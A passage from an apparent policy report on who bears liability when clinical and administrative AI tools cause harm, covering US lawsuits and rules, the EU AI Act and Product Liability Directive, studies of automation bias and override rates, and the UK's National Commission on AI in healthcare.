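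One sample clause in the guide offers customers better terms. It makes the vendor liable if outputs miss an agreed standard of accuracy, and requires the customer's written approval before the vendor changes the underlying language model. The customer remains responsible for clinical decisions. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* says that health care buyers are in a buyer's market and should bargain for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, information for monitoring the tool, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. A large hospital group may get all this, but a doctor in a small practice who clicks "I agree" on a software update accepts the vendor's terms as written.

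### Blame for disagreeing with the tool

The doctor in the example followed the tool. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a jury would have been harsher if the tool had raised an alert and the doctor had dismissed it.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient later died. The researchers varied whether an AI tool was involved and what it found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

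| What the participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often the tool's negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Bernstein calls the increase when the AI was right an "AI penalty", and suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right. Telling jurors the error rate made them more lenient, so doctors and hospitals have a reason to obtain that figure before they need it in court. However, the 33% is for radiologists who agreed with the tool, so it doesn't show how much disclosing the error rate would help a radiologist who overruled the tool.

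In another mock trial, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty. In the other, the radiologist also looked before seeing the AI's result, and 53% found a breach, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

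The second look made the radiologist seem more careful, even though the conclusion and the injury stayed the same. A hospital's workflow often determines whether radiologists have time for two looks and whether they see the scan before the AI's result. So the hospital's choices can affect a radiologist's chances in court as well as their accuracy.

Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a concern among legal scholars that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would face more liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, so the German doctors stood in for those experts.

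Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

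| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points among the US public, whichever dose the doctor gave. It made a significant difference for German doctors only when the dose was non-standard, and for the German public only when it was standard. The AI's agreement never lowered a rating, so these results give little support to the scholars' concern.

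The differences are modest, and they are in ratings on a scale rather than in verdicts. The participants didn't hear rival experts or discuss the case with other jurors. All the German doctors came from four university hospitals. Participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, which may have influenced how they judged every decision.

A doctor can lose a case after following the tool or after rejecting it, but in these experiments rejecting it looks riskier. A doctor worried about being sued therefore has a reason to follow advice they doubt, especially when it matches standard care. This gives the vendor some influence over what counts as reasonable practice, even though under its terms the tool only informs the doctor's judgement.

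### The American Medical Association's proposal

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, proposed dividing responsibility for clinical AI among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, each with distinct duties. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't be expected to keep AI from harming patients when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control. This is close to Elish's argument about moral crumple zones.

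The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Addressing them makes sense because a court could assign half the fault to a vendor, and a contract could still require the hospital to pay the vendor's share.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA says a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible if it causes harmful errors.

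The AMA gives the example of a tool that uses incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis to make a plausible recommendation that the doctor may be unable to check. Shielding the doctor from liability is easy to defend in that case, but harder in the hypothetical sepsis case, because the doctor could see that the patient's blood pressure was falling.

The phrase "as intended" would probably cause the most litigation. Vendors commonly state in their terms that a tool is no substitute for professional judgement, so a vendor could argue that a doctor who simply accepted a "low risk" score wasn't using the tool as intended. If that argument succeeded, doctors would lose protection in the cases where they want it. The law would need to specify what a doctor has to check. It could, for example, protect a doctor who examined the patient and recorded a reason for agreeing with the score.

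### Who objects, and why

Hospitals generally support making developers responsible for monitoring their systems, arguing that many tools are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to find. The AMA's proposal would still hold hospitals responsible for tools they make doctors use. A hospital could fairly object to being held responsible for model weights it can't see, but it has less excuse for a threshold it could have changed.

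AdvaMed, the trade group for medical device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to regulating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers can make a similar argument about liability. A vendor doesn't examine the patient, often doesn't control the quality of the hospital's data, and can't stop a hospital from using a score for something it wasn't built to do. If vendors had to pay for every bad outcome, they might raise prices or stop selling to small hospitals.

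Silvertooth thinks vendors would benefit from accepting more of the risk, because careful clinicians will eventually read the terms and lose trust in a product that leaves them with all the risk. That may persuade a company selling to individual psychiatrists. A vendor whose alerts are built into a hospital's records system faces less pressure to do so, since the doctors using the system didn't choose it.

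Protecting doctors from liability could also leave patients worse off. Doctors usually have malpractice insurance, and a claim against one depends on familiar questions about symptoms and treatment. If the law removed that claim, the patient would have to sue a vendor over software whose workings are secret, and the vendor's contract might shift responsibility to the hospital. Cohen expects the parties to blame each other, which would harm the patient less if all of them were in the same lawsuit. Protecting doctors only after someone else had compensated the patient would avoid much of this problem.

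Another objection is that doctors who can't be sued will check less carefully. The experiments on accountability only partly support this, since their results were mixed, and doctors would still answer to a licensing board. The objection is stronger for decisions like the one in the example, where the doctor had information that the tool may have weighed badly and was the last person able to act on it.

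One speaker at an AMA panel took a less protective position, saying doctors who use AI should understand that "they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The speaker also called for developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do. Disclosure would make that responsibility fairer, but a doctor who learns that a threshold misses half of sepsis cases still can't change it.

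### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. US courts are still working out whether software counts as a product. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

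Under the directive, the injured patient would have to prove that the sepsis tool was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the vendor was at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how the company presents it and how people can reasonably be expected to use it.

Several rules address the problems Cohen describes. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor remains responsible for defects introduced by updates it controls.

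Under the directive, a company also can't use contract terms such as "advisory only" to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, and a mistake by someone else, such as the doctor, doesn't reduce that liability. The terms might still affect what level of safety people were entitled to expect. A vendor will probably argue that nobody should expect a risk score to catch every case, and a court could agree. Catching only half of all cases would be harder to defend if the vendor had sold the tool as an early warning.

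A hospital could be liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Choosing a threshold from the vendor's menu seems unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model might, depending on how far the vendor had planned for it. European hospitals that adapt their tools therefore have reason to settle with the vendor beforehand which changes it has planned for, just as US hospitals have reason to settle their indemnity clauses beforehand.

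The directive leaves national malpractice law in place, so the patient could still sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence. It covers only some harms to individuals, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or lost income alone doesn't qualify, so teachers like those in Houston, who risked dismissal over a score, would have no claim under it.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

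A US employment case offers another way to hold a vendor liable, one that doesn't depend on whether software is a product. Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

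Workday replied that it wasn't his employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. But federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the traditionally human job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company doesn't become an agent merely by selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants, because the employer still decides how to sort them. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency.

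In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 or over whom the tools had screened out since September 2020 could ask to join. The group could be very large, because Workday said its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, and can ask the court to break up the group after both sides have exchanged more evidence.

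Under the agency theory, liability depends on what the tool does in practice, whatever the contract calls it. If employers never see the candidates the software rejects, it matters little that the terms describe its output as a recommendation. The theory doesn't transfer directly to the sepsis tool, because it depends on discrimination laws that mention agents, and a doctor still sees the patients who score low. In employment cases, the employer also remains liable, so a rejected applicant can pursue claims against both companies.

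### Does liability follow control?

In the United States, liability depends only loosely on who made which decision. In the sepsis case, the vendor chose the default threshold of 70, the hospital could have changed it, and the doctor could have treated the patient anyway. The law can hold each of them to account for their own part. But the doctor's part is the easiest to prove, because the chart records the blood pressure and the decision to wait, while evidence about the vendor's choice of threshold is in the vendor's files. Contracts can move the vendor's share of the liability to the hospital, and jurors may penalise a doctor who overrules a tool that turns out to be right.

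Europe's directive will shift liability for physical injuries toward the companies that control the software. US legislators could do something similar without shielding doctors completely. They could make it easier for patients to obtain evidence about a tool's settings, and make clauses unenforceable if they require a hospital to pay for harm caused by settings it could neither see nor change. The hospital in the example could have lowered the threshold, so it would still be responsible for that setting.

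## Laws on disclosure and human oversight

Lawsuits usually reveal how a vendor configured its tool only after someone has been harmed. Some laws try to act earlier, by making vendors explain their tools to users or by requiring that a person can overrule the output. The United States has tried both approaches for health software but is about to drop much of the disclosure requirement. The European Union's AI Act combines both requirements across many kinds of work, but its main duties don't apply yet.

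### Thirty-one facts about each tool

Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified patient-record software in the US have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. The facts, often called a model card, include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in tests and how the vendor will maintain it. The rule covers both risk scores and language models that write clinical notes. Vendors also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

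The government's technology policy office, then called ASTP and now ONC, explained the rule to clinicians in *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024). The hospital decided which staff could see the facts and where, and nobody was obliged to read them. A vendor could enter "unknown" for some of the facts, and the guide told clinicians to treat that as a signal about the tool's quality.

If the rule had existed in 2018, a hospital committee might have learned from the card that Epic's first sepsis model was trained on billing codes and used antibiotic orders as an input. That would have been a good reason to test the model before switching it on. The card would have helped a nurse less, because knowing that the model uses antibiotic orders isn't enough to tell how much one order has raised a particular patient's score. The card's funding entry could reveal a hidden sponsor like Purdue,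 if the vendor filled it in honestly.

### The withdrawal

In December 2025 the office proposed to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to "fully remove" the model card requirements. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removes the model card requirements. It also removes the duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

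The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so in early December vendors are still formally required to give their users the 31 facts.

When it proposed the rule, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, reports three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects the rule as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

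Clinicians probably did ignore the cards. Most public comments opposed the removal anyway, and some rightly pointed out that the cards' actual readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor tools. A doctor in the middle of a shift can't change a tool's training target, but these teams can refuse to buy the tool, or compare the vendor's stated accuracy with their own results a year later. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, though small hospitals may not get them.

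The argument based on the nondiscrimination rule is weaker. The rule requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to find and reduce discrimination resulting from the tools they use in patient care. In 2024 the same office recommended the model cards for this, because they showed whether a tool used race, sex or disability as an input. Without the cards, hospitals lose a guaranteed source of the information they need to meet this duty, which still applies to them.

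### The FDA's test of independent review

Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision instead of directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't primarily rely on the software, which in effect means the professional's check replaces the FDA's.

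The current reading of these conditions is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is final but not binding. According to a consultancy's transcript of the version dated 29 January, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- which inputs it needs and how good the data must be
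- in plain language, how the vendor developed the algorithm, on what data, and how it performed in clinical studies
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected values.

The advice applies whether or not the software is proprietary, but a vendor can follow it by summarising its method and does not have to release the weights.

Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output and will be more prone to automation bias. The guidance compares two tools that predict heart attacks and similar events from the same information. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against the tool that estimates future risk in general, but it does regulate the one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It would probably regulate a sepsis alert too. Covington's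 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the 2026 version moved the existing limit on urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth and still does not define when a decision is time-critical.

The FDA is right that reviewing takes time, but it judges the time available by how urgent the decision is, even though the professional's employer often decides how much time there is. A tool for non-urgent decisions could pass the FDA's test and then be used by a doctor who has four minutes per case. The law's criteria also include what the vendor intended users to be able to do, and the FDA expects vendors to test this with real users only "in some cases".

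Some of the FDA guidance's assumptions about display also look doubtful. It treats a prioritised list of options as leaving judgement with the doctor. Yet in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists adopted a wrong answer far more often when it headed a ranked list than when it appeared alone. The study was small, but the FDA cites no evidence to the contrary.

Much of what the FDA recommends overlaps with the model cards, so a vendor that wants to stay outside device regulation still has a reason to disclose similar facts after 28 December. But the vendor judges whether its own software meets the conditions, and nobody checks unless the FDA chooses to. Tools for administrative work, such as predicting which patients will miss appointments, had model cards under the old rule but are not covered by the FDA's test.

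### What the EU AI Act asks of each side

The AI Act divides duties between the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many tools used for policing, managing workers, deciding on public benefits and assisting judges, as well as AI in medical devices that need outside certification. A European version of Houston's teacher scores would probably count as high-risk, and so would most sepsis alerts.

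| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Vendor | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures |
| 14 | Vendor | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |

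Article 26 comes close to requiring professional standing. It requires the training that judges and police officers in the Basque Country lacked, and a regulator could argue that Poland's job-centre advisers didn't have the "necessary support". But the article has no rule on volume targets or minimum time per case, so a deployer could appoint a trained and authorised reviewer but give them too little time.

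Article 14 relies partly on awareness of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan were presumably aware of it after their course on AI, and wrong advice still misled them. Article 13 requires the vendor to state the system's accuracy but doesn't specify which measure to use. The vendor of the invented sepsis tool could truthfully report 95.6% accuracy at a threshold of 70, where the tool misses half of the ill patients.

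None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses, such as employment and benefits, were due to start in August 2026, before the technical standards for meeting them were ready. The EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Many tools on the market before these dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

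### When a local change makes the hospital the vendor

Under Article 25, a deployer legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification" to it. This is a change that the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose. The deployer then takes on the vendor's duties for the modified system, including risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment of compliance with the act. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large organisation. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that version, but it must cooperate and share the necessary information.

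A hospital is very unlikely to become a tool's provider by choosing a threshold from a range in the vendor's instructions. Retraining the second version of Epic's sepsis model on local patients probably wouldn't make it the provider either, if the vendor had planned for retraining and covered it in its assessment. But a hospital could become the provider if it changed the training target of a high-risk tool like the Optum score from cost to chronic conditions. That change would remove much of the bias, and it could also bring extra work that the hospital would avoid by leaving the biased target alone.

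So Article 25 does discourage some local control, especially the deepest kind. But a hospital can make a model worse by retraining it badly, and a vendor can't reasonably answer for a version it has never seen. Making the organisation that changes the goal responsible for the result also follows the principle that people should answer for what they control. However, the vendor largely decides which changes count as planned. Customers have room to adapt the tool if the vendor documents a wide range of thresholds and a method for retraining, but if it documents a single setting, any other choice is legally risky for them.

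The same article also covers general-purpose tools. A hospital that sets up an ordinary chatbot to triage emergency patients turns it into a high-risk system and becomes its provider. This rule is sensible when the hospital chooses that use deliberately. It works less well when doctors gradually start using a chatbot for clinical work, because nobody may realise that the hospital has taken on a vendor's duties.

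### Green's objection

Requirements for human oversight could also make things worse. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies assume that a person can catch a tool's mistakes, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't do this reliably, even when they have explanations and the power to override the tool. He argued that requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, which makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error.

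The argument's first step is too strong as a general claim. Allegheny County's screeners caught many of the scores that were too low, but they could see the underlying records and had experience from before the tool was introduced. A legal right to override a tool does not provide that access or experience.

The claim about legitimacy has better support. The Wisconsin court accepted a secret score in Eric Loomis's case partly because the judge could weigh it against other evidence. The developer of the heart-screening tool in Alabama escaped liability because its licence left the final decision to doctors. EviCore and naviHealth answer criticism of their software by pointing to the doctors who make every denial, as laws such as California's require. In each case the presence of a human reviewer helped to defend the tool or its vendor, in court or in public, whether or not the reviewer could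 have caught a mistake. The Houston case shows that a judge can discount the reviewer's presence, but that court had the district's own written targets as evidence.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead. These rules would have forced Illinois to explain its 100% scores before caseworkers saw them. They would also delay good tools, and small agencies would struggle to produce the evidence. Meanwhile, families and defendants would still face unaided human decisions, which have their own biases.

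### Testing whether oversight works

A less drastic reply to Green is to keep oversight rules but require proof that the oversight works. Airports do something like this with baggage screeners. Software inserts images of weapons into some X-ray scans, and the employer records how many the screener notices. An insurer could similarly add files with recommendations known to be wrong to its reviewers' queues. A hospital could use past or simulated cases instead, since a planted error must never reach a real patient's treatment.

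A test that plants errors in the tool's output would have to match working conditions. Reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the tool's own. The test would also have to include cases where the tool fails to raise an alert it should have raised. Even so, a regulator would learn far more from finding that reviewers caught, say, 12 of 40 planted errors than from reading a policy that reviewers may override the tool. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", but it doesn't prescribe a test like this.

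### Why an override rate proves little

Counting overrides takes much less work because the software can record them automatically. According to ONC, the US rule required certified records to let clinicians give and export feedback on rules-based alerts, and that feedback could include whether they accepted, ignored or overrode each alert. The guide describes this feature only for rules-based alerts, not for predictive models.

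The resulting percentage is easy to misread. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 50 of them.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Overrides that introduced an error | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 90 | 150 |

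Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 5%. Office A's reviewers caught every error. Office B's reviewers made the results worse than if they had followed the tool every time. Office C's reviewers never made a bad override, but they missed three-quarters of the tool's errors. A minimum override rate would treat the three offices the same, and would give staff at a fourth office with an excellent tool a reason to overrule good advice.

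What counts as an override can be unclear. According to Nonalgorithmic, the software in Medicare's WISeR pilot approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians' review. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Nonalgorithmic calls these reversals, and they may be. But if the software passes on whatever it can't approve, as Medicare's description of the process suggests, the clinicians were deciding open cases rather than overruling the software. Some doctors may also have sent in missing documents before the clinicians' review.

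A blind check by independent reviewers, like the one that could test WISeR's clinicians, would show whether overrides are good if it covered both accepted and overridden recommendations. An override log is still useful for deciding what to investigate, such as a rate that halves in the week after a software update or a reviewer who never disagrees with the tool. But managers who discourage overrides, as some did in Poland, could also use the log to control staff by identifying who overrides most often.

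### Written reasons

Another remedy is to require reviewers to write down the reasons for their decisions. A reason gives the affected person something to challenge, and writing it down may prompt the reviewer to look at the evidence. The rule should also require reasons in a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, so that agreeing does not become the easier option.

The history of government record-keeping suggests that requiring reviewers to give reasons may not make their reviews more careful. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that US courts have long dealt with decisions too technical for them to judge by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons. These requirements increasingly became "procedural proxies for substantive review", and the paperwork grew. In one example, changing a single number in an air-pollution standard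 took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. A reviewer with a quota has even less incentive to write thoughtful reasons, and can now ask a language model to draft them, perhaps the same model that made the recommendation.

Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI tools, which means testing the system and not just reading the explanation. Agencies would keep a file on each tool's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the substance of the rule a tool applies, the agency would need a new legal process, as it would to change the written rule. This would address unannounced updates that leave a threshold in place but change its effect. The proposal is for US government agencies, so it would not bind a private hospital or insurer.

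### How much a reviewer has to check

A model card describes a tool in general, but a reviewer with 200 outputs to check also needs to know which are likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimated how much that information is worth. Models from four families did six tasks with financial documents, such as extracting the terms of an investment fund, screening names against a list and checking whether an account balance added up.

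Each model worked in three ways. In the first, it gave only its answers. In the second, it also cited a source passage and stated its confidence in each answer. In the third, it did all that and then checked its own work. Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would inspect the answers with the lowest confidence first and could stop once no more than 1% of all the answers would still be wrong. Ahuja set the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

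| What the tool provided | Answers correct | Share a person must check | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 set-ups |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Sources, confidence and a self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The 100% follows from the method, since a reviewer who has no sign of which answers are doubtful can't safely skip any. Sources and confidence allowed a reviewer to skip about half of the answers, but didn't make them more accurate. The self-check saved slightly more reviewing but made the tool take about twice as long. It also broke the error limit one more time than the simpler version, which is too small a difference to mean much.

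The study also suggests that buyers should distrust demonstrations. Of 72 combinations of task, model and method, 57 got everything right in at least one run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard that covered accuracy over repeated runs, consistency, genuine citations and informative confidence. Ahuja based that standard on professional experience, so other buyers might set a different one.

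These figures are probably optimistic. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which were tidier than real ones. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The citation check confirmed that a quoted passage existed, but not that it supported the answer. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors were especially likely to follow wrong advice when its source seemed to fit.

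Most importantly, no human reviewers took part. The calculation assumes that a reviewer will correct every wrong answer they inspect. At 94.8% accuracy, 1,000 answers contain 52 errors. If the cut-off leaves 10 of these in the unread half, the reviewer has to catch the other 42. If the reviewer missed a third of those, 24 errors would remain, more than twice the limit. Missing that many would not be surprising, given the experiments on wrong advice.

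The method would also need adapting for other professions. A reviewer can look up a fund's management fee in the document, but no passage in a patient's chart confirms a 20% risk of sepsis. When a tool reports its confidence, someone has to choose the level above which nobody checks the answer. If the vendor supplies that level as a default, the vendor decides which answers go unchecked.

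## What professional bodies, hospitals and unions can do

A hospital committee can set an AI tool's defaults before the tool goes live instead of leaving them to the vendor, and a union can bargain for a say in the decision. The United Kingdom has begun to organise some of this nationally.

### The UK's National Commission

In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. Two National Health Service (NHS) doctors led the commission, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. It published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission could only advise, but the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and will publish a timetable by spring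 2027 (Patient Safety Learning, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026).

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities. When a manufacturer sells to a provider, the contract should state which risk controls each will maintain. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the reason, which is that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. Health departments would also produce a toolkit for judging whether a hospital is ready for a particular product. Hospitals that share their methods would get access to a collection of other hospitals' methods.

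The commission wants regulators to monitor a device throughout its working life instead of relying on one approval. New models could start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation based on their results. Manufacturers would report declining performance, and those that broke the law could face fines. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices. It will also test ways of monitoring devices after deployment, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

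These plans are for medical devices, but many of the tools doctors use most aren't legally medical devices. According to HTN, the MHRA recently confirmed that the current device rules don't cover some products that only transcribe consultations, summarise them or draft letters for a clinician to review. The MHRA told users to consider for themselves what they need for safe deployment. The hospital's own check may therefore be the only one a note-drafting tool gets before a doctor starts signing the notes.

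According to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), the government expects professionals to get better information about tools, clearer responsibilities, more training and easier ways to give feedback. It helps if a nurse knows that a threshold misses half of the ill patients and can report it, but someone still has to be able to change the threshold.

### What the 761 respondents said

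MHRA (2026) summarised 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. About two-thirds came from individuals. Respondents chose whether to reply, and the organisations included vendors as well as hospitals and medical colleges, so the percentages don't measure national opinion. They are more useful for comparing groups of respondents.

Half of the health professionals thought existing liability law was unfit for AI, and another 36% saw gaps in it. Healthcare providers answered similarly. Among industry respondents, 62% said the law worked in most cases but left some uncertainty, and 14% said it was sufficient. Most respondents in every group, including 54% of those from industry, thought the transparency rules were inadequate.

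Professionals and the providers that employ them disagreed about how strict the rules were. Of the professionals, 52% called the current framework too loose or somewhat loose, and 37% called it restrictive. Of the providers, 38% called it loose and 48% called it restrictive. Some of the difference may be because hospital managers see how many months a purchase takes, while doctors work with the tools they are given. Given this disagreement, a hospital's purchasing department should not be assumed to represent its clinicians' views.

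Respondents split three ways over whether the professional, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable when AI contributes to harm. But an industry organisation wanted responsibility to depend on "who controls what", and a health professional wanted liability to "align with control". These two may agree on that principle because it does little to determine who is liable when several parties share control, as they do over a threshold. A contract could resolve this by recording in advance who is responsible for the setting.

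### How professional bodies replied

Most replies were favourable, though many appeared in the MHRA's own press release as supportive quotes. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate health professionals, said professionals need clarity about what is expected of them. The Royal College of Radiologists particularly welcomed the support for monitoring and promised a national lecture series on AI for all doctors. Lectures alone may not achieve much, since the doctors in Pakistan whom ChatGPT misled had just completed a 20-hour course.

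Medical Protection, which advises and defends doctors, was pleased that the commission recognised the danger of clinicians becoming a "liability sink", an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone. It was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. The complaint is fair, because a contract that allocates risk controls may do little for a doctor in court if the doctor is still the easiest party for an injured patient to sue.

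HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in England's health service, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that patients and professionals must be able to "influence the process of governance" through easy ways of raising concerns. It has also opened an investigation into AI that listens to consultations in hospitals.

Hospitals will have to do most of the work of monitoring AI in the NHS. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to do this at the scale now needed.

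### Five powers for a hospital committee

In 2025 the American Medical Association published a governance toolkit with eight steps for health organisations, including making an executive accountable, forming a working group, writing policies, evaluating vendors and monitoring tools in use. A hospital that has never done this could sensibly start with these steps. But a working group that completes them all still can't change a setting if the contract gives that right to the vendor. The table shows how a purchase contract could give a committee the powers it needs.

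| Power | Contract term that would secure it | What the hospital must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target and threshold | The vendor names the training target, reports missed cases and false alarms at several thresholds, and keeps its indemnity in force if the hospital picks another one | A decision about how many false alarms are worth one missed case |
| Test locally | A trial with the scores hidden from staff, before full payment; access to every score and its time; freedom to publish the results | Patient outcomes and someone to analyse them |
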